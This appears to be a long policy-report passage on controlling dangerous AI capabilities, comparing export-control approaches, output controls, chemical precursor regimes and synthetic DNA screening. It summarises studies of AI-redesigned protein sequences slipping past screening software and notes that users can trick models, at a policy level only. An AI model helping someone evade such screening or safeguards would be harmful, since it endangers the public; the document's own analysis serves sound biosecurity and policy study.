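A government with clear authority would still have to decide which models to control. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. A *capability-based* control applies to any model that can do something dangerous, even if other models can do it too. An *incremental-risk* control applies only if the model adds materially to what an adversary could already get elsewhere.

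The case for the incremental approach is that restricting a widely available ability hurts the supplier and its customers but denies attackers very little. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign products and encourage other countries to develop them. Suppose a rival to the model in the worked case would raise an attacker's chance of success to 2.5 in 100,000. If the attackers switched to the rival, withdrawing the first model would prevent 500 expected deaths a year instead of 2,000. If the rival were just as useful to attackers, withdrawing the first model would prevent none.

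Supporters of the capability-based approach reply that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Their approach is also easier to run, because an agency has to test only the model in front of it, whereas an incremental test requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model. Hoefer worries that agencies will favor the broader approach because it is easier, whether or not it is right. It could cover nearly every frontier model, since nearly all of them can do something sensitive. Anthropic argues that no developer can make a model fully resistant to users who try to trick it. If so, a rule that treated any successful trick as grounds for withdrawal would stop all new releases.

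The incremental approach has a serious flaw of its own when several developers have equally dangerous models. Suppose ten companies each offer a model like the one in the worked case. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because attackers would use one of the other nine. Yet the ten models together add 2,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator could avoid this by applying one standard to all ten, and by counting an ability as "already available" only if the government could not withdraw it. Under that definition, Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 was better evidence than its comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which another letter from Lutnick could have restricted.

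Either approach needs a published threshold, and in June there wasn't one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, but Hoefer notes that no public standard links the center's findings to particular restrictions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise attributes the government's reliance on blunt tools to the lack of a trusted process. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could publish technical criteria through a holding category on the control list, which would at least let other developers check whether the criteria covered their models.

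### When the answer is the controlled item

Controlling dangerous answers instead of whole models would avoid some of these problems, and existing law may already do it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export rules define controlled information by its content, so a missile design is controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military equipment, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model gave information in at least one category that the State Department's weapons rules would probably control. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong.

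The article concludes that the company hosting the model is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access and on what terms. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can owe a penalty without knowing about the violation or intending it. A developer tricked by a user would therefore have no automatic defence. Accomplice law, by contrast, does not hold a developer liable if it knows nothing about the user.

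The exemption for published information limits the developer's legal risk, but perhaps less than it seems to. A model can combine scattered findings into guidance that no paper contains, and a private answer to one user is not itself a publication. Neither department has said authoritatively when an explanation of published information counts as new information.

A developer would struggle to apply these rules to each answer. Classifying a technical document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Refusing every topic that export law touches would make a model far less useful to engineers and scientists. This is less of a problem for biological weapons, because a developer can refuse to answer a narrow set of questions for anyone who has not passed a customer check, regardless of nationality.

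### Do the rules get in the way of safety testing?

Export law can also restrict the people who test models for biological danger. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that many leading specialists are foreign. A tester's questions, the model's answers and the final report may all contain controlled information, and showing that information to a British colleague in San Francisco can count as an export to Britain. A licence can take a month or more, but developers try to finish testing within weeks, so they may be tempted to use only American testers or to test less.

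The Commerce Department's rules are less of an obstacle than this suggests. As Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, some biological technology needs no licence if it goes to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries, including most Western allies, that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules on military biology are much tighter and have no such exemption. Americans also may not provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this ban doesn't cover honest testing, but want the government to confirm this.

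There is fairly little evidence that export rules have weakened actual tests. It consists mainly of OpenAI's October 2025 request to the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The June order then gave a clearer example by cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute partway through its evaluation of the models.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a counter-argument to their own position. A developer may be liable if its released model gives controlled information to foreigners, which is a reason to test the model carefully first. They propose keeping this incentive and removing the obstacle through clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for the government to inspect.

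### Nationality as a filter

A nationality check lets through American attackers and foreign attackers with permanent residence in the United States, while excluding a vast number of harmless people. Suppose, as before, that 60 of the 100 would-be attackers are foreigners abroad and 40 are Americans, and that 900 million of the billion users are foreign. One foreign user in 15 million is then an attacker, compared with one American in 2.5 million, so the check would exclude the group whose members are less dangerous on average. These proportions are invented, but nationality would have to be a strong clue to someone's intentions to justify excluding so many people, and there is no obvious reason why it would be for lone attackers.

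Nationality is a better indicator of state weapons programmes, because their scientists mostly live in the state concerned. To block these programmes, a short list of countries would work better than a rule against all foreigners, and the military-intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited already has such a list. Even then, a state programme could hide its location or have someone with an American account ask its questions.

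### The worked case under these controls

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Does it stop an American attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Licence needed to send the weights abroad, but not to answer foreign users | Not covered | No |
| An order like that of June 2026 | Licence needed for every foreign user | No effect on copies already downloaded | Only if the developer has to switch everyone off |
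| Controls on answers | Licence needed to give controlled information to a foreigner | Probably no exporter when someone runs a downloaded copy abroad | No |

An order like the June one would have protected people from the American attackers only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written. If the developer in the worked case switched its model off for 18 days and nobody could use a substitute, the shutdown would prevent about 100 expected deaths. If the developer could exclude only foreigners, it would prevent about 60. After about five weeks, a permanent safeguard that halved the added danger would have prevented as many deaths as the full shutdown, and lawful users could have kept using the model.

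The best argument for letting a government have this power is that the threat of a shutdown may be what gets the safeguard built. The power also takes account of the severity of harm and applies before anyone dies, unlike most of the liability rules. The drawback in June was that one official could withdraw a product worldwide without publishing his evidence.

To control the open-weight version, Commerce would have to act before the weights were published, because its rules generally exempt published software. An order against publication would also face the objections in the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion on encryption. The June letter reached Anthropic three days after Fable 5's release. If the model had been open-weight, thousands of people could have downloaded it by then.

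## How do chemical precursor controls work, and do they reduce harm?

Chemical precursor controls place legal obligations on sellers of a few ingredients needed for harmful projects, and mostly leave other products alone. Some have sharply cut the supply of illegal drugs, but seldom for long, because producers found another ingredient or seller. These controls are aimed much more narrowly than the June 2026 export order, which led Anthropic to switch off two AI models for everyone.

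Precursor controls are easier to enforce on chemicals that few firms make or buy. Suppose a harmful product needs ten ingredients, nine of which are sold in every supermarket. Restricting those nine would inconvenience millions of shoppers, and a patient criminal would still collect them. If the tenth is made by six factories and sold to a few hundred firms, a small team of inspectors can get to know every seller and buyer.

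A controlled chemical may be used almost entirely for lawful purposes. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) estimates that the European Union lawfully uses 10.6 million tonnes of drug precursors a year, in products from medicines to fertiliser. In 2023 authorities recorded seizures, stopped shipments and thefts of about 541 tonnes, or 1 tonne for every 20,000 used lawfully. The total amount that criminals obtained is unknown and may be much larger. Still, legislators control these chemicals even though most of them would easily pass the Betamax test.

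### A ban on a purpose, with lists for the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, combines a very broad ban with fairly short lists of specific chemicals. The treaty text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces it) counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon by default. Chemicals intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, are exempt "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The treaty therefore already bans making any poison for use as a weapon, including one that nobody has invented yet.

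*Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC), explains that the treaty's condition about types and quantities stops people from abusing its condition about intent. Anyone can claim a peaceful purpose, but a company that uses 2 kilograms of a toxic chemical a year will struggle to explain why it has 5 tonnes in a warehouse.

The treaty's three lists, called schedules, tell companies what to declare and inspectors where to go.

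| | Kind of chemical | Declarations | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Few or no uses except as weapons or their precursors | Approved facilities only, with a limit of 1 tonne for the whole country | All of those facilities |
| **Schedule 2** | Some commercial uses, but a significant risk | Plants handling more than 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Plants handling more than ten times that amount |
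| **Schedule 3** | Industry makes it in large quantities | Plants producing more than 30 tonnes a year | Plants producing more than 200 tonnes a year |

Under the treaty, the rules for a chemical therefore depend partly on how severe its harm could be, which is never a factor in the Betamax test. A few kilograms of one chemical can lead to a plant inspection, while a factory can make 29 tonnes of another without declaring it.

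The treaty has worked well against the weapons that governments declared, but less well against governments that cheat. Members declared stockpiles of 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial gas that is on none of the schedules. The purpose rule made those attacks illegal, but routine inspections didn't help because chlorine has so many lawful uses that nobody tracks it.

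A rule this broad can also cover conduct its drafters didn't have in mind. American prosecutors used the statute that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the chemical weapons conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant to treat a local assault as a matter of international arms control.

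### Export lists

The Australia Group, which has 43 member countries, began in 1985 after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies. Members agree on common lists of precursors, equipment and organisms, but the group isn't based on a treaty, so each member requires export licences under its own law. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. Members also back up the lists with catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items that may be intended for weapons.

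A smaller group of like-minded countries can add to its lists more easily than the 193 members of a treaty can. The treaty's members added a new group of nerve agents to Schedule 1 but did not add the agents' precursors to the schedules. The Australia Group added 22 precursors to its own list, according to Costanzi (2020). But the group's rules bind only exporters in member countries, and neither China nor Russia is a member.

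### Drug ingredients in American law

American law controls drug precursors mainly through the businesses that handle them. Companies that make, import, export or distribute the most important ones must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). For sales above a threshold, they must identify the buyer and keep a record for two years. They must also report orders of extraordinary size, unusual methods of payment or delivery, and other signs that a buyer may be making drugs.

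A supplier commits a crime by distributing a listed chemical while knowing, or having "reasonable cause to believe", that someone will use it to make an illegal drug. The supplier doesn't have to want the buyer to succeed. If sugar had been a listed chemical under such a rule, the wholesalers who supplied the illegal stills around Utica could have gone to prison. Courts disagree about what "reasonable cause" means. Some require something close to actual knowledge, while others ask what a reasonable person with the same information would have concluded.

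*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how Congress took almost 20 years to extend its controls on the main ingredients of methamphetamine to sales at the pharmacy counter. A 1988 law covered the bulk powder but not finished medicines. Later laws covered some tablets and then large retail sales, but exempted certain packaging. Each time, producers switched to whatever the new law had left out, and eventually they were buying ordinary cold medicine.

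Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of those medicines, and a federal law then covered the whole country. Shops had to keep the medicines out of customers' reach, limit how much each person bought, ask for identification and record each sale in a logbook. The burden of the controls, which had fallen on a few chemical companies, now fell on ordinary people buying medicine for a blocked nose.

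### Explosives ingredients in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, regulates household and industrial chemicals that people can turn into bombs. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use certain chemicals above a set concentration. For some of these, a country may license people to use higher concentrations, up to a second limit, after considering the applicant's need, criminal record, storage plans and possible alternatives. Another group of chemicals remains on open sale, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases.

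Professional buyers do not need a licence, but they must pass a customer check. The seller must ask who they are, what their business is and what they want the chemical for, and judge whether the answers fit together. For example, a farm chemical is a plausible purchase for a farmer but probably not for a hairdresser. Sellers do not have to repeat the check for a year if the customer's orders stay much the same, and they must keep the information for 18 months.

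Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. The regulation mentions customers who

- seem unclear about what they will use the product for
- cannot plausibly explain that use
- want unusual quantities, combinations or concentrations
- will not prove who they are or where they live
- insist on odd forms of payment, such as large amounts of cash.

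A shop assistant can apply this list without knowing any chemistry. The regulation also lets a country restrict a chemical that is on neither list if the country has reasonable grounds to think someone could use it in a bomb. The country must tell the European Commission, which can overrule the restriction within 60 days.

One part of the American rules weakened in July 2023, when Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapse. The programme had required about 3,200 high-risk plants to protect dangerous chemicals against theft and sabotage, and to have their staff checked against a terrorist watchlist. Without that authority, inspections and compulsory checks stopped.

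### What happened when two suppliers closed

The best evidence that precursor control can work comes from 1995, when the DEA shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects of the shutdown.

| | Change at its largest | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
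| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Down 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. If the drop in hospital admissions faded steadily over the 18 months, the closures prevented four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a real benefit from action against two companies, but much smaller than a permanent 50% cut.

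Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes their explanation that the success was "the result of a highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted anyone could repeat it for heroin or cocaine, whose ingredients come from more scattered sources.

Dobkin and Nicosia then studied the later pharmacy restrictions with Matthew Weinberg. Because states acted at different times, they could compare states that had restrictions with those that did not yet. The number of laboratories police discovered fell by 36%. The fall was 54% for laboratories that could make two to eight ounces at a time, but only 22% for the largest ones, and the 22% figure could be due to chance. The true decline may have been slightly larger, because the logbooks gave police new leads that may have helped them find more of the remaining laboratories.

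Yet people seem to have used as much methamphetamine as before. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in price or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, and purity, if anything, rose a little. The small laboratories had supplied only part of the market, and imports from Mexico were increasing at around the same time. Although the restrictions did little about addiction, they still helped neighbours, because home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste.

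Mississippi went further and required a prescription for the same medicines. The economists Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but found no effect on price. The result may have been worse in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found little sign of a public health benefit there and a growing role for organised crime, which is better than amateurs at finding new supplies.

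Some studies are more encouraging. D'Este found that the American pharmacy restrictions reduced drug-related crime. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies by James K. Cunningham's team, which linked controls on ingredients of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine to lower purity and fewer hospital admissions. Because a single team produced much of the favourable evidence, replication by others would be reassuring.

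The widest survey, *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (2025), systematically reviews 37 interventions and classes 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. The effective ones had impacts such as doubling the price or reducing recent drug use by 43%, and these lasted from a few months to seven years. The others targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, concentrated on small operations, or failed when suppliers found new sources or routes. That success rate is not bad for drug policy, and the reasons for failure are specific enough that a legislator could look for them in advance.

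### Did the explosives rules prevent attacks?

Nobody knows whether chemical precursor controls reduce harm. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) evaluated an earlier version of the EU regulation on explosives precursors, which had applied since 2014. Of the national authorities that reported, 70% thought explosives precursors had become harder for the public to get. Large online retailers had almost stopped selling the restricted products, and sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases. Hobbyists had mostly found safer alternatives.

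But the number of attacks using these chemicals had risen since 2013, and so had the number of deaths. This doesn't show that the rules failed, because terrorism in Europe had increased for other reasons and there might have been more bombings without the restrictions. The European Commission called the rules "a key factor" in preventing attacks, but its evidence didn't establish this. It had admitted that it could not separate their effect from that of police work and other measures, and much of the relevant information was secret.

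According to the evaluation, some terrorists had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professionals. The earlier regulation didn't define "professional", and it let any company buy the chemicals, whether or not its business needed them. Countries handled licences so differently that one approved 86% of applications and another approved 1%. The 2019 regulation closed some of these gaps by defining professional users and requiring customer checks, but someone with a registered business who lied convincingly could still buy the chemicals.

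### Lists fall behind

In 2023 European authorities seized about 142.5 tonnes of *key precursors*, the chemicals that contain the core of a drug molecule. About 90% consisted of *designer precursors*, which criminals create to get around the lists of controlled chemicals and which have no known lawful use outside research. The European Commission describes a repeated pattern in which it lists one of these chemicals and seizures of it fall, but another is already about to replace it. Listing a chemical can easily take a year, and criminals can design a new one in less time.

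To illustrate the effect of this delay with invented numbers, suppose regulators take 12 months to list each new substitute and producers then need 3 months to switch. Producers would be short of ingredients for 3 months out of every 15, or a fifth of the time. If regulators cut the delay to 3 months, producers would be short half the time. If producers always had the next substitute ready, there would be no shortage, however quickly regulators acted.

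The fentanyl trade has a similar problem. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), a University of Virginia analysis of chemical shipments to Mexico, found that suppliers were few and concentrated, with China the largest source, which seems similar to the American methamphetamine market of 1995. But when China controlled three fentanyl precursors in 2024, online sellers advertised alternatives, according to the Lowy Institute's *US-China fentanyl deal will not stop America's opioid crisis*. Controls gain little from having few suppliers to police if each supplier can sell a substitute. The article acknowledges that American fentanyl deaths have fallen since 2023 and that Chinese controls may have contributed, along with wider access to medicine that reverses an overdose.

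Governments may leave a dangerous chemical off a control list for decades even when they know about it. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but they were still not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia at first objected to listing them and dropped its objection once other countries accepted additions that it had proposed. Members agreed in November 2019 to the changes, which were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty began and took effect in June 2020.

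The attack in Salisbury broke the treaty under the purpose rule, even though the poison was unlisted at the time. Listing the poison later changed who must declare such chemicals and submit to inspections. A broad ban doesn't become outdated, but someone has to discover violations, and the lists determine where inspectors routinely look.

The European drug rules show that a broad power can be weak when its use is optional. A catch-all clause lets countries act against suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals, but only a few have adopted such measures. Officials have also struggled to find enough evidence to intervene when a chemical is legal to sell. Companies report few suspicious transactions, even for listed chemicals. In 2023, 16 countries received a total of 324 reports, and seven countries received none. That year, European authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors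 that criminals had diverted from lawful trade.

### Listing whole families

One response is to control a family of related chemicals, including members that nobody has yet made. Chemistry World reported that the 2019 additions to the treaty included five new families. In March 2024 the United Nations body for drug control added several relatives of known precursors to its own list, although police had never found most of them. The United States, Canada, Mexico and China have also begun to control precursors by family.

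For finished drugs, the main American example is the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025. It made permanent a 2018 emergency order that had banned all fentanyl-related substances as a class, so that chemists could no longer stay within the law by slightly altering the molecule. The US Department of Justice testified that the order greatly slowed the arrival of new variants. But American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, mostly because of fentanyl itself, which was already illegal, rather than its variants.

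Family-wide rules also restrict chemicals that might be harmless or useful. Some scientists opposed the class-wide fentanyl ban because it covered compounds that nobody had tested, and the 2025 Act simplifies permission for research to help with this. The European Commission compared two versions of a family-wide rule. The narrower one would cover at most 200 designer precursors, and researchers would only have to notify the authorities before using one. The broader one would cover 300 to 400 and require a special licence. Notification seems the better choice for chemicals with almost no lawful trade, because it takes an honest laboratory very little effort and a large shipment that nobody has notified is suspicious in itself.

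### Could AI find a way around the lists?

*The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) warns that AI tools can suggest unlisted chemicals that do the same job as listed ones. Governments update the treaty's schedules by consensus, often after someone has used a new chemical to cause harm. Researchers use similar software to design medicines and pesticides, so banning the tools would hinder that work.

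The article is an opinion piece, and it predicts only that AI will make the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". An AI's suggestion can be wrong, and someone must still obtain the materials and do dangerous laboratory work. The biology trials found a wide gap between answering questions and getting results in the laboratory, and chemistry may well have a similar gap. But a control that relies on attackers not knowing about the alternatives will weaken as AI improves.

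Jogalekar wants regulators to use the same tools to predict likely substitutes and to judge chemicals by their effects as well as their structure. This would help investigators, but a shop assistant or customs officer can only compare a name with a list, so experts would have to turn their predictions into named chemicals or chemical families in advance. Publishing those predictions would also give attackers ideas. European retailers had a similar but milder worry in 2018, when they opposed labels that would identify explosives precursors on the shelf. As a compromise, regulators could share the most sensitive predictions only with manufacturers and customs laboratories, though small sellers could not be expected to follow a list they had never seen.

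### When do the controls work?

The results depend heavily on the market for the ingredient.

| | Sellers | Ways around the control | Lawful buyers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 supplier closures | Two dominated | New sources, after some months | Mostly businesses | Large effect that faded |
| Pharmacy restrictions | Thousands of shops | Imported drugs | Anyone with a cold | Fewer laboratories, same drug use |
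| European designer precursors | Criminal networks | A new chemical | Almost none | Producers keep switching |
| European explosives rules | Many shops and websites | False business claims, unrestricted products | Professionals and a few hobbyists | Less available, effect on attacks unknown |

Controls work best when there are few sellers, because inspectors can watch them closely. The ingredient must also be hard to replace. The fentanyl case suggests that difficulty of replacement matters more than the number of sellers, since a handful of companies with a large catalogue can get around a list of controlled chemicals as easily as a thousand can.

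Lawful buyers must be able to show who they are and why they need the product. A paint manufacturer has a registration number, a business address and a history of similar orders, so the check takes minutes. A teenager who does chemistry as a hobby has none of these and may have to give it up. Controls therefore burden lawful buyers least where most of the lawful demand comes from organisations.

Chemicals are also easier to control because they are physical. A producer uses them up and has to buy more, which gives the authorities another chance to notice, and a seizure reduces the producer's supply. A buyer who wants 500 times as much as any honest user is also easy to spot, as the doctor who ordered the morphine was. None of this is true of a file. An attacker needs only one copy of an AI model, the same as a student does, and can use it indefinitely.

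The evidence from drugs may underestimate how well precursor controls would work against a lone attacker. Drug producers have steady customers, large profits and years of practice at finding suppliers, so they can afford to lose several shipments while they adapt. A person planning a single attack lacks these advantages, and may give up or make a mistake when the first supplier asks an awkward question. However, far fewer failures are acceptable in a control meant to prevent a catastrophe than in drug controls or background checks on gun buyers. A state weapons programme would have the money to adapt and the ability to cause a catastrophe.

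### The worked case

None of the four regimes covers the AI model in the worked case, because it is not a chemical. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a purpose rule much like the one for chemical weapons, including the condition about types and quantities, but it has no schedules or inspectors. American law applies the same idea by making it an offence to possess a biological agent in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Both rules would apply to the attacker, not the developer.

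A legislature could apply a chemical seller's duties to the developer of a hosted model. Under the "reasonable cause to believe" standard, an automatic flag would not be enough to make the developer liable, but continuing to help with pathogens would be legally very risky if the user's account was one of the 180 on its reviewers' shortlist. Under a reporting duty like Europe's, the developer would have to report all 180 account holders to the authorities within a day, even though 90 of them are innocent. Neither duty would achieve much for an open-weight model.

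Controls on a physical ingredient have a great advantage because they work the same way whichever model the attacker used. Suppose every attacker needed a certain material, and checks on its buyers stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Expected deaths would fall from 3,000 a year to 1,500. A filter on the hosted model that removed half of the model's added danger would prevent only 1,000 deaths a year, because it would not reduce the 1,000 expected without any AI. The billion people who use the model would also not notice the checks on buyers.

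If the controls instead faded as they did after 1995, from stopping half the attacks to stopping none over 18 months, they would prevent about 1,100 expected deaths in total. Supervising a few suppliers would still be well worth the effort, but authorities would have to keep finding new points to control.

The treaty's quantity thresholds are much harder to apply to biology. They make sense for chemicals because the amount of poison in a chemical weapon roughly limits the harm it can do, so inspectors can safely ignore small quantities of most chemicals. But a virus makes more of itself, so a sample too small to see could start an epidemic.

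## What could play the part of the precursor in AI-assisted biology?

Synthetic DNA is the best candidate. A chatbot supplies only text, so someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence still needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from a company. That company can check the order whichever AI model the customer used. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also considers controls on biological data, general-purpose AI models and specialised biological AI tools. Data and models are files, so they are harder to control than a chemical.

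### How a supplier checks an order

A DNA molecule is a chain of units called nucleotides, which scientists write as letters. To order DNA, a customer sends the supplier the sequence of letters. A careful supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and has staff check who the customer is. If the software flags a match, staff ask what the DNA is for, then fill the order, refuse it or report it. Many flagged orders are legitimate, because vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses.

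Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe how synthesis screening developed. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the buyer properly. The American government published guidance in 2010, and the larger suppliers agreed on common checks, but both were voluntary, and a company could save money by skipping them.

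Some laboratories no longer need to order all their DNA from a supplier, because they own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. The synthesiser's manufacturer then has to build the check into the machine.

### Which rules apply now

| | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Policy issued in November 2026, with full effect from October 2027 | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |
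| **European Union** | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Up to 5% of yearly worldwide revenue |
| **United Kingdom** | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Published in October 2024; ministers are considering a law | None |

The American rules began as a 2024 framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the framework's first stage, planned for April 2025, covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50 and required suppliers to look for short pieces that fit together into something dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November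 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Under the new policy, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

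But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy. An attacker working at home has no grant to lose, so the policy would stop them only if their supplier also screened its private customers.

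*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes specialists who welcomed the policy but saw other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders below the 50-nucleotide minimum and customers who split their purchases among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that older benchtop machines escape the rules, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for all its new work.

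Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants legislators to combine them early in the next Congress. The politics look unusually favourable, because major American DNA companies support a rule for the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by researchers, national security experts and former White House officials, also called for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

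The EU proposal is broader than the American policy because it applies regardless of who funds the buyer. It is part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as meant mainly to make the industry more competitive. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that the proposal would cover benchtop machines and require suppliers to report as well as screen. The European Commission justified a common rule partly by pointing out that national rules differ or don't exist.

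The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but there are no penalties for ignoring it. Ministers may now amend existing law to require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

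### Do suppliers catch dangerous orders?

Suppliers do well on tests they know about. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly exercise in which suppliers label 1,000 sequences. NIST grades 400 of them, 200 that should be flagged and 200 that should not. As of July 2026, the median supplier caught 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, just above the 95% pass mark, which means it missed six or seven of the 200. Suppliers that take the exercise are probably more careful than those that don't.

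NIST has also placed 12 real orders for DNA containing fragments of smallpox and related viruses, which it needed to help develop diagnostic tests. The supplier asked further questions before filling nine of the orders and filled the other three without any follow-up. Those three were not necessarily screening failures, because a supplier may have correctly judged the fragments safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The nine follow-ups also give some idea of the burden on honest buyers, since even a government laboratory had to answer questions about most of its orders.

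In a harsher test, reported in 2024, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 filled them. Selling those pieces was legal, but the result suggests that voluntary checks were easy to get past at the time.

AI could make a dangerous protein harder for the software to detect by redesigning it so that its sequence no longer resembles a known one. A study led by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested four screening programs on sequences redesigned this way. Before any updates, one program flagged only 23% of them. After updates, the programs flagged 72% on average, and 97% of the sequences that looked most likely to work.

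The researchers used computer predictions to judge which sequences would work, and did not make the proteins. NIST later tested AI redesigns of harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that a redesign could have the right predicted shape but not function like the original. So an attacker who changes a sequence enough to get it past the software may also ruin the protein, and would have no easy way of knowing.

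Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave the four updated programs a harder test, with the redesigned sequences broken into smaller fragments. Two could reliably detect fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still concluded that the field urgently needs other methods because the AI tools will also improve. This is a milder form of the problem with designer drug precursors, since the regulator can fix the software in months without passing a new list into law.

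### Finding the supplier that doesn't check

Good screening software doesn't help if an attacker orders from a company that doesn't use it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen orders. Others may screen without saying so, and the largest suppliers are more likely to screen, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than that fraction.

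American law could reach well beyond American companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly affect about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already say they follow the industry's common checks.

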